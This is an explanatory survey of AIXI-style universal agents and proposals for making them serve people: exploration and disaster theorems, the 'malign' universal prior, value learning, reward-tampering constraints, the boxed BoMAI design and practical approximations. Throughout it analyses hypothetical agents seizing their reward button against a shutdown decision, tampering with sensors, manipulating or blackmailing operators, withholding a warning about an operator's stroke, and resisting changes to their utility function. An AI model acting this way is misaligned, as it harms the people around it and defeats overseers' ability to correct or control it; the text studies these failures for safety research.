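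Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores fully enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal eventually meets disaster, provided that no course of action in its environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Any event that the agent's history can record will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability.

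The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a particular wall nine times and never will again. There is a computable environment that matches its history but gives maximal reward forever after the tenth jump. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump again. The same argument applies after the tenth jump and every later one.

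If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape only by losing access to its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. (They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the opportunity.)

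A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal agents. The same result holds for Thompson sampling and Inq even if the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem applies to any event, so it covers the death of a supervisor, as long as that death would show up in the agent's history. An agent that explores everything will eventually either cause the death or lose the ability to. It may cause the death even if it doesn't expect to gain anything, because it also tries actions that its evidence suggests are useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. They propose an agent that leaves exploration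 to a mentor.

### Reasoning beings inside the universal prior

Leike and Hutter chose their machines to make AIXI fail. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior might produce misleading forecasts even on an ordinary machine, because some of its programs contain intelligent beings who want to influence those forecasts.

The prior weights a program only by its length, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years loses no weight for being slow. Such a program can be very short. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement of the argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose few rules produce very rich patterns. If reasoning beings evolve in some of these universes, they might work out that other people's forecasts depend on programs like the one they live in. In a story from the forum discussion *response to what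 does the universal prior actually look like*, a civilisation finds that a Turing machine with 22 states describes its entire physics, and comes to suspect that it exists inside someone's universal prior.

These beings could try to control the part of their universe that serves as the program's output. They would make it reproduce the data from a camera in our world long enough to gain influence, then change the output just before an important decision.

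Their program would have to compete with an honest one that simulates our own physics. The honest program must also specify where in the universe the camera is, which may take many bits, since nothing in fundamental physics marks it out. The beings could find the camera by reasoning about which forecasts matter, so their program would not need to contain its location. Suppose, purely for illustration, that either universe takes 100 bits to describe:

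| Part of the program | Honest program | Manipulated program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Where to read the output | 400 bits | 150 bits |
| Share of the beings' effort spent on our camera | None | 200 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 450 bits |

The manipulated program would have 2⁵⁰ times as much weight as the honest one. If the beings' output took 250 bits to locate instead of 150, the honest program would have the same advantage. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people on both sides accept that the conclusion depends on them.

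Critics replied that the beings could not know which part of their universe counts as output. A gigantic beacon might matter to them but have no connection to what the program prints. Defenders answered that the beings could at least choose at random among the possibilities, and would do otherwise only if they found something better. The critics doubt that the beings would do this.

Another reply is that the beings might prefer to spend their computing power on themselves. To find the forecasts worth changing, they would have to simulate many universes and work out where people use the universal prior for major decisions. In return they would get a small influence, which they would have to share with beings in other programs who want the opposite. This objection is plausible, but it would have to hold for nearly all such civilisations, since a few determined ones could be enough to change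 the forecasts.

If Christiano is right, AIXI would be easier for the beings to manipulate than a predictor would be, because AIXI tests only forecasts about actions it takes. They could therefore imitate the dogmatic prior by forecasting accurately as long as AIXI does what they want and predicting zero reward for any other action. If they wanted people to flourish, AIXI might help us, but only because of what they led it to expect.

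### What a claim about AIXI has to specify

Whether AIXI would kill people to secure its reward depends on the universal machine, the horizon and the history. Some universal machines give AIXI a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect later punishment if it departs from a particular policy. If that policy is to do nothing, AIXI harms nobody as long as doing nothing earns a little reward. If the policy is to attack people, AIXI attacks them even if it would earn more by leaving them alone. The expected punishment has no effect if AIXI counts only the next reward. It also has no effect if AIXI has already departed from the policy and been rewarded, because it has learned that the expectation was wrong.

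Designers who wanted to choose a machine whose dogmatic policy never injures anyone would first have to write a program that behaves well in all circumstances, because the policy must be a program that gives an action for every possible history. AIXI would then do little more than imitate that program, and they could run the program instead.

The protection would also depend on how much reward AIXI expects from obeying. Suppose ε is 0.01, the supervisors decide to end the project, and AIXI learns that its reward will fall to 0.001 per step if it obeys. If the ordinary part of its prior leads it to expect 0.9 per step from seizing its reward, that plan is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step, nine times as much as obeying. No choice of machine can make AIXI value people for their own sake, because the machine affects only the weights of programs, and the equation still adds up only rewards.

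AIXI's failure to explore can also protect people for a while. If a supervisor once stopped it from covering its camera, AIXI may conclude, like the agent with the doubtful button, that another attempt is not worth the lost reward, and so never learn that the supervisor has since left. But if it sees the supervisor's empty chair and predicts that an attempt is more likely to succeed when the supervisor is away, it can revise its estimate without trying again.

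## Proposals for universal agents that serve people, from 2012 on

AIXI's equation adds up only rewards, so researchers who wanted an equally general agent that would serve people had to change it. Some replaced reward with a score that depends on the state of the world. Others kept reward but limited which rewards count or which actions the agent may take.

### Learning what to value

The idea behind many of these proposals dates from 2011. According to *value learning*, a wiki article on LessWrong, Dewey proposed an agent comparable to AIXI that has a pool of possible utility functions instead of a reward signal. Each utility function gives a score to every history, and the agent assigns it a probability that depends on what has happened so far. The sum of rewards in AIXI's equation gives way to an average:

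value of a future h = Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h)

P(U | h) is the probability the agent would assign to the utility function U after experiencing h. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains why later probabilities matter, using a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.6 to your being at work, a correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning you first reduces the value by 0.1. Flying straight to your workplace is worth 0.6. Phoning first is worth 0.9, because the drone will then know which delivery is correct. If it scored the future with its present probabilities, it would still value a delivery to your workplace at 0.6 after the call, so it would have no reason to phone.

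The post argues that this design rules out wireheading in the traditional sense, because the rule P(U | h) is part of the agent's definition and altering a chip does not change it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly observes that a capable reward maximiser works against each safeguard its designers add, but that this problem disappears when the agent instead evaluates futures with a utility function.

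However, someone has to write the rule, and the drone may be able to exploit it. If the rule accepts any message that you are at home as proof, and your home is closer, the drone can gain by sending the message itself. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, established when problems of this kind arise for some types of agent, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids them. A better rule would ignore the drone's own messages, but an agent can also change what people really want. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that drugs people to make its job easier.

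### Asking a model of the world what people want

In 2012 Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposed to learn people's values before letting the agent act. His design has two stages. The first is an agent that only observes and builds a model of the world, including the people in it. AIXI averages over all programs that fit its history, but Hibbard's agent picks the single program q with the highest value of

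P(h | q) × 4^(−length of q)

where h is the history so far. These programs have finite memory and can include chance. The agent can always find the best one, because a program that simply lists the history scores 4⁻ⁿ if it is n bits long, and no longer program can beat that. It only has to check programs of up to n bits, though for any realistic history there would be far too many.

While this agent learns, separate surrogate agents talk to people on its behalf. Hibbard proved that the learner would report its most probable model accurately and do nothing else. Its score depends only on the history and the program, so it has no reason to consider the effects of its report. But the surrogates have to be safe AI systems of human-level ability, which is much of what the proposal is supposed to deliver.

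The second agent uses the model to choose actions. It asks the modelled version of every living person to rate each possible future between 0 and 1. Hibbard preferred these ratings to a written list of values because people describe their own values inaccurately. The agent then adjusts the ratings so that it gains more by helping those who are worst off, and averages the results. One suitable adjustment turns a rating x into x(3 − x)/2. Raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.135 to their adjusted rating, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

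Hibbard saw that such an agent might change people so that they gave higher ratings. He therefore uses a model of each person as they were when the agent started, which explores a simulation of the future and rates it. Drugging someone does not raise the rating, because the model of the undrugged person gives it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes this method as judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. The list of people is also fixed, so the agent gains nothing by creating new ones who are easy to please.

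This agent would have no reason to tape a picture over its camera, because its utility depends on what its model implies about the world, and the model includes the tape. If the world involves chance, the agent also has a reason to keep the camera clear, since it needs observations to estimate what is happening. Hibbard noted that this second reason disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned to predict everything.

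Hibbard offered no proof that the second agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. He argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction a rating close to 0. This is reassuring only if the model correctly predicts how people would rate futures unlike anything they have experienced. He also left open how often the agent should update the human values it uses. Old values would no longer represent the people alive, but he saw risks in letting the agent's utility function change. In 2015 he called his design "collectivist and intrusive", and said that it did not match his own political instincts.

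### Programs without labels

To write a utility function for human welfare, designers must specify which parts of the agent's model represent people. AIXI's programs are strings of bits, and nothing in them marks which part represents a person. Programs that predict the same percepts can represent people in different ways, or not at all. An instruction such as "maximise the number stored at bit 5,000" might refer to healthy people in one program and to the weather in another. Even if designers decoded the most probable program, the next percept might rule that program out.

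Hibbard's simulated interviews partly avoid this problem. The agent can send a question into the model and read the reply through the same channel that the surrogates used, so it does not need to know where the model stores the person. But the reply is only a predicted percept, and a program might predict very well what people say about their lives without representing how they fare. A program that predicts ordinary conversations well may also fail to predict how people would answer questions that nobody has asked before.

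Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, identified this as an obstacle to changing AIXI's goal. They proposed to split each hypothesis into parts. The agent looks for one shared program S that can reproduce each stretch of its history from a short separate description:

U(S, qᵢ) = xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a stretch of percepts and qᵢ is its description. For a robot in a town, S might describe what streets and people generally look like, while qᵢ would specify who is in the current scene. The agent can attach a lasting value to such a description, which it cannot do with a program for its entire history. It can then look for patterns among the descriptions and attach values to more abstract states.

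### An agent that adopts the values of others

In Potapov and Rodionov's design, supervisors reward the agent while it is inexperienced, and it records which states led to high rewards. It then pursues those states for their own sake and partly or completely ignores later rewards. If it recorded the right states, it gains little by seizing the reward button, but it might record the wrong ones. For example, if supervisors always smile before they press the button, the agent may come to value smiles.

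Potapov and Rodionov tested the idea with a simple learning program in a small Markov environment. The agent repeatedly travels from a starting point through ten levels of five states each. Every move gives a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, representing physical pleasure and pain. One of the five final states is dangerous, and leaving it brings a "social" reward of −100.

After a training period, the experimenters changed all the somatic rewards, so the agent had to learn new routes. One version of the agent kept receiving the penalty. Two others stopped receiving it, and one of these added the values it had learned during training to its new rewards. The table shows the average reward per action, with the reported percentage of bad states in brackets. The averages include the penalty even for agents that no longer received it.

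| Environment | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, learned values remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 0.48 (2.1%) | 0.0 (30.2%) | 0.43 (2.1%) |
| Results involve chance | 0.073 (9.2%) | −1.14 (78.4%) | 0.076 (8.9%) |
| Chance leads only to nearby states | 0.16 (3.1%) | −0.85 (60.0%) | 0.17 (2.1%) |

The percentages cannot be shares of all actions, because 30% of actions at −100 each would bring the average down to about −30. Even so, the agent with remembered values clearly did about as well as the one that still received the penalty. But the experimenters gave the agent a ready-made list of states, and the danger stayed in the same place. The test therefore shows that remembered values can replace a missing penalty, but it leaves out the hard part, which is finding the right states.

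The agent could also learn values by watching others. Potapov and Rodionov give it hypotheses that consist of an environment and any number of other agents, each with its own program and history. A hypothesis with no other agents is the kind AIXI normally uses. In a test with one other agent, the hypothesis that included that agent was longer at first because it had to describe the agent's rewards and learning method. After enough cycles, it predicted so much better that the total description of the history became shorter, so a universal prior would then favour it. But the test used the correct description of the other agent and did not examine how a learner would find it.

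In their final experiment, the empathic agent repeated one action in a given state for a while and counted how often that state came up. If the state came up more often than with other actions, the empathic agent concluded that the other agent liked that action. The other agent then earned almost as much as it did when the empathic agent received the other agent's rewards directly.

Such counts could misrepresent what people want. A patient may keep returning to hospital for a treatment she hates, and a gambler may return to a casino that is ruining him. The method also tests actions on people before it knows whether they want them. Potapov and Rodionov said they could not prove their approach safe, and compared it to raising children. They also left open what should count as an agent, and noted that a universally empathic agent would adopt the universe's values if the universe itself is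 best described as an agent.

### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward signal throughout the agent's life, but their agent uses observed rewards to learn a utility function and tries to maximise utility instead of reward. A supervisor has a true utility function that the agent does not know, and gives a reward equal to the true utility of the present state. The agent may have tampered with its sensor, so the reward it observes can differ from the one the supervisor gave.

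Everitt and Hutter proved that, without a further constraint, an agent with this change still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. It can tamper with the evidence until the most probable utility function is easy to satisfy.

In their example, a chess agent considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to a neutral position. The true function, which has probability 2/3, gives −1 to a loss, and the false one gives 1. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the observed reward fits only the false function, so the agent concludes that its goal was to lose and that it has achieved this.

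To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare the agent's ordinary prediction of its sensor's reading with the reward it should expect given its current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action might lead to.

| Plan | Forecast for the sensor | Forecast from beliefs about utility | Value without the constraint | Allowed? |
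|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor intact | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

The constrained agent chooses the neutral position without anyone having to give it a list of forbidden ways to tamper or find the sensor in the agent's model.

The main theorem states that, for every allowed action, the agent's value reduces to

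V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

where s is a possible state, u is a possible utility function and P(u) is its present probability. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to manipulate it. The constraint achieves this by ensuring that no action can be expected to shift the agent's beliefs about utility in a particular direction, a condition close to a principle that Armstrong had proposed. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would violate the condition.

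They also ran an experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. A reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only among actions that passed the test, and in most configurations of the experiment, all of those actions left the sensor intact.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for future work. The two forecasts must also agree whenever the sensor is intact, and nobody knew how to guarantee this with priors as broad as Solomonoff's. Some tampering passes the test. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 goes unnoticed in the neutral position because both utility functions predict 0 there. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor this way, but might do so by accident.

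One of the candidate utility functions might assign high utility to high sensor readings in themselves. Every observed reward is consistent with this function, whether or not the agent has tampered with the readings, so the agent can never rule it out from experience. Everitt and Hutter hoped that its prior probability would be too small to matter. Their model also treats the supervisor's utility function as fixed, so it does not cover an agent that changes what the supervisor wants.

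### A sealed room

The proposals above try to give the agent a better goal. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper on unambitious AGI instead keeps reward as the goal and tries to make the outside world useless for getting it. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1.

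BoMAI runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and maximises only the reward of the present episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 40 and take over a power station. BoMAI loses the rewards for the last 60 steps, and nothing that happens at the power station can increase the rewards for the first 40.

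BoMAI also explores differently from AIXI. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all its actions, and this is more likely the more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero quickly enough for the sum of its squares over all episodes to stay finite. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy this, and BoMAI would then call the mentor about 14 times on average in the first million episodes. They also proved that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn. They expected BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but did not prove this.

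The room does not fully solve the problem, because BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. It might form the hypothesis that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell of its computer, even if someone changes that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past data as well as the true one. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually alter the cell.

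Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the prior. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only a fixed number of memory cells during an episode. Each of these cells multiplies the program's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The true hypothesis needs to track only the room during an episode, and can compute what happened outside afterwards. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects the present episode's rewards must also simulate that world during the episode, which should take more memory. If it needs 20 more cells and β is 1/10, its weight falls by a factor of 10²⁰.

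They call a hypothesis benign if its rewards correspond to something in the real world that the present episode's actions cannot influence by way of events outside the room. Their safety theorem concerns the most probable hypothesis, which is the only one BoMAI uses for planning. As β approaches 0, the probability that this hypothesis is benign in every episode from some point on approaches 1. The theorem requires these assumptions:

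- BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment.
- Any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt. As indirect support, Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public set of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This fits the idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but those programs were far simpler than BoMAI.

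A smaller β can also make BoMAI learn more slowly. If a false hypothesis uses 100 fewer cells than the true one and β is 1/10, β alone gives the false one 10¹⁰⁰ times as much starting weight. BoMAI would need about 332 bits of evidence to overcome that.

The theorem also does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

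Even a BoMAI with no goals in the outside world might mislead its operator, because it gets reward for answers that convince him. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in the next episode for the best objections to its previous answer, so that people gradually become better judges. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. This defence works only if he knows what to avoid, since he might help BoMAI without realising it.

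### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In another 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter described an agent that does not need a sealed room. It takes a set of its most probable models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. The designers decide how much of the total probability the set must cover. A human mentor can take over when the agent is too pessimistic to explore.

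Suppose the agent runs a factory and receives a reward of 0.8 per step. Models with a total probability of 95% predict that a new process would bring 1 per step, and a model with the other 5% predicts 0. AIXI expects 0.95 and adopts the process. A pessimistic agent that has to cover 99% of the probability must include the model that predicts 0, so it values the new process at 0 and keeps the old one. If it had to cover only 90%, it could leave out that model and would adopt the process.

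Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event, given an assumption about its models. The designers do not have to specify which events they fear. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that fits the entire history and predicts that reward will stop if the event occurs. Such a model resembles the threat in the dogmatic prior, but here it makes the agent avoid new dangers. If nobody has ever died because of the factory, the agent avoids causing the first death. The protection weakens once such a death has occurred, because the event then has a precedent.

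They also proved that the agent's reward eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while it calls the mentor less and less often. Because it is cautious, the agent may never find policies that are much better than the mentor's. In the factory example, it gives up an expected reward of 0.15 per step. More pessimism makes the agent safer but increases such losses. The agent also never becomes asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, which would require it to keep trying dangerous things.

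### Which utility functions AIXI can take

Most of these designs replace or restrict reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) asked more generally which utility functions can take its place. They were partly responding to the 2022 argument that an agent like AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards those creators chose. Their version of AIXI keeps the universal prior but can maximise any continuous utility function of the history, and the environment need not send rewards.

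A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted reward is continuous. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, everything after step 20 can change the total by at most about one millionth. A utility that is 1 if humanity survives forever and 0 if it ever dies out is not continuous, because no finite period of survival determines which value applies.

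If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can press a button once and receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. Waiting from step 10 to step 100 raises the reward from 0.9 to 0.99, and waiting one step longer is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They proved that an optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous.

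Continuity also rules out utility functions without an upper limit, because only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step. If utility had no limit, at least one possible next step would always leave it unlimited. Choosing such a step every time would produce an infinite history. No beginning of that history, however long, would settle its utility, so the function could not be continuous.

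Peter de Blanc had shown in 2009 that, under fairly general assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined for a universal agent with unlimited utility. A program of n bits has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, but the utility it predicts can grow much faster than 2ⁿ. If a 10-bit program predicted 4¹⁰ happy people and a 20-bit program predicted 4²⁰, they would contribute about a thousand and a million to the sum, and longer programs would contribute even more. The sum does not converge, so an agent that valued every additional happy person equally could not determine whether saving a life was better than taking one. An upper limit on utility solves this problem, but the agent may care very little about additional people once it is close to the limit.

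Wyeth and Hutter also considered how to interpret the universal prior's missing probability. If it is the probability that the agent dies, the utility function must assign a value to histories that end. They knew of no strong argument for this interpretation, and proposed treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every way of distributing this probability over possible continuations and assumes the worst one.

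The choice between the two readings can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but leaves a probability of 1/2 that no percept comes. The reward at step t is again weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If it means ignorance, and every possible reward is either 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

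Reading missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same result when 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation gives 0 reward forever. The readings differ when rewards lie between −1 and 0. Under the ignorance reading, the agent expects −1 at every later step, so it lacks the motive for suicide that the death reading creates. The ignorance reading also makes a policy's value easier to approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that assuming the worst is justified, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

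This version of AIXI could maximise human welfare if someone could write welfare as a continuous function of actions and percepts. The theorem guarantees that the agent has a best policy for the function it receives, even if that function measures welfare incorrectly.

### No reason to harm, and a reason to help

An agent may have no reason to harm people and still not value their welfare. Suppose BoMAI notices from the operator's typing that he may be having a stroke. Sixty steps remain in the episode, and it expects a reward of 0.8 for each. If it warns him and he leaves to see a doctor, it loses an expected total reward of 48. It therefore has a reason to keep quiet, unless his condition would soon stop him from entering rewards. The safety theorem covers only the agent's ambitions outside the room, so it does not guarantee the operator's safety.

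An agent that valued welfare would warn the gambler. It would also have reasons to influence the world outside, to keep itself running, and to resist people who wanted to change its utility function. These could be good reasons if the function was right, but a mistake in it could affect everyone. For example, an agent that learned values from people's visible behaviour might keep the gambler in his casino. BoMAI would have no interest in whether he went, as long as its theorem held.

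Designers might use an agent that meets only the first aim to help with the second. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an unambitious agent would let people safely explore solutions to other problems, and one such problem is how to specify human welfare. BoMAI would then get its reward for a specification that convinced the operator, so the operator would have to tell a good specification from a persuasive one.

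## Approximations that run, and whether the argument applies to them, from 2009 on

AIXI and AIXItl are far beyond any real computer, but Hutter wanted AIXI to guide practical work. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it the "gold standard" for practical general-purpose programs, which it compares to game programs that approximate minimax, the exhaustive search for a perfect move. Whether AIXI's dangers matter in practice depends partly on how closely a real program can approximate it and which of its features that program keeps.

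### Degrees of incomputability

Leike and Hutter asked in 2015 how far AIXI is from being computable. Mathematicians rank incomputable problems by the help an ordinary computer would need to solve them. Some problems need an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever halt. Harder problems need a stronger device that can tell whether programs using the first device will halt.

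A quantity is limit computable if an ordinary program can print an endless series of guesses that converges on it. For example, whether a given program halts is limit computable. Another program can guess "no", run the given program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody can be sure of it. Leike and Hutter argued that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

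No version of AIXI is computable. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could run it and serve as an environment. This environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed the policy, and 1 forever after the first departure. Suppose it had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in AIXI's prior. AIXI would eventually learn to expect a reward of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from following the policy. Departing would then be worth more, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

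When two actions are tied, even a program that makes a series of guesses at the best action may never settle on one. Suppose going left and going right are both worth exactly 0.5, and the program's estimates for them are 0.48 and 0.47, then 0.491 and 0.493, then 0.498 and 0.497. Both estimates converge to 0.5, but which one is higher may keep changing forever. AIXI may take either action in a tie, but the program cannot find out that there is a tie.

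An infinite horizon adds another difficulty, because Hutter's definition for that case counts only rewards from futures that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever without giving any more. An agent that follows the definition takes the tiny reward. Applying the definition also requires knowing which programs will keep printing percepts forever, which is harder than knowing whether a program will halt.

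Both difficulties have remedies. If any action within a chosen margin of the best is good enough, a program can keep its current choice until another action is clearly ahead, and it will eventually stop switching. The definition can also count rewards received before the environment stops, as in Martin and colleagues' account of death. Leike and Hutter proved that, with both changes, a near-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable on every universal machine. The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so the agent loses little by accepting it.

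Their proof that the original infinite-horizon AIXI is not limit computable uses a universal machine built for the purpose. Their results leave open whether an AIXI with a fixed lifetime is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

A limit-computable agent is not necessarily fast enough to run. AIXItl is fully computable, yet it would need billions of years to choose an action even if its programs were limited to 100 bits.

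### A version that plays small games

Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues described what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; final version 2011). Their program, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two computationally demanding parts of AIXI's equation, learning from the universal prior and planning through every possible future.

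The program learns by context-tree weighting, which considers only rules that predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. Each rule is a tree of questions, such as whether the last bit was a 1 and, if so, whether the one before it was too. Each branch ends in a probability, which the program estimates from what has followed the pattern of bits on that branch so far.

If the rules can look back at most two bits, there are five possible trees. The tree that ignores the past starts with a weight of 1/2, and each of the others starts with 1/8. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) explains that this prior penalises large trees, much as the universal prior penalises long programs. With six bits there are more than 200 billion trees, but the method can still calculate their exact weighted average because it combines them branch by branch instead of listing them.

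The program plans by simulating hundreds or thousands of possible futures, drawing the percepts at random from its learned model. It more often simulates actions that have done well so far, and its estimates approach the true values as the number of simulations grows.

Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door immediately loses 45 points on average, and opening one after a single report loses 6.5. Opening one after two reports that agree gains about 6.7, so the agent has to accept the small losses from listening before it opens a door.

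The table gives the results, along with the experience and search time the program needed to play nearly optimally. The last column is for a simpler planner that uses the same learned model, tries each next action and assumes random moves after that.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Reward per cycle | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
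| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker has only three cards, but the program needed five million cycles to reach the best possible average reward against its opponent, 1/18. Planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Veness and colleagues thought that in most of their games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

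The program also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Each replacement has a drawback. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 26 bits and the trees use only the last 96 bits, which cover fewer than four cycles. If a lock opened because of a code the agent had entered a thousand cycles earlier, the program would model the opening as random. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound.

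Limited planning also weakens exploration. In the earlier example with environments A and B, trying right is worthwhile only if more than four cycles remain. The Pac-Man agent looks four moves ahead, so it would never have tried right on its own. Veness and colleagues therefore made the program act at random, almost always at first and then gradually less often.

MC-AIXI-CTW chooses actions by their expected reward, as AIXI does, but its games cannot test the argument about reward seizure. They contain no supervisor, and a plan to take control of someone's reward button would be unlikely to fit within the two to twelve moves the agent looks ahead.

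### Agents that predict themselves

In 2023 Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which keeps AIXI's universal prior but removes the search through possible futures. It has two models, one that predicts the environment and one that predicts its own actions. To evaluate an action, it uses both models to estimate the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will.

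Legg and Hutter's playground slide example shows the difference. Suppose resting at the bottom earns 1 per step, climbing earns 0, sliding down earns 16, and two steps remain. AIXI values climbing at 16 because its equation assumes that it will then choose the best action. If Self-AIXI predicts a 10% chance that it will slide after climbing, it values climbing at 1.6 and prefers to rest for a total of 2. But whenever it reaches the top, it slides, because sliding earns the most there. Each slide updates its self-model, and once it expects to slide at least half the time, it values climbing at 8 or more.

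*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. The agent in the example must reach the top a few times before it can learn that climbing brings reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise warns that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

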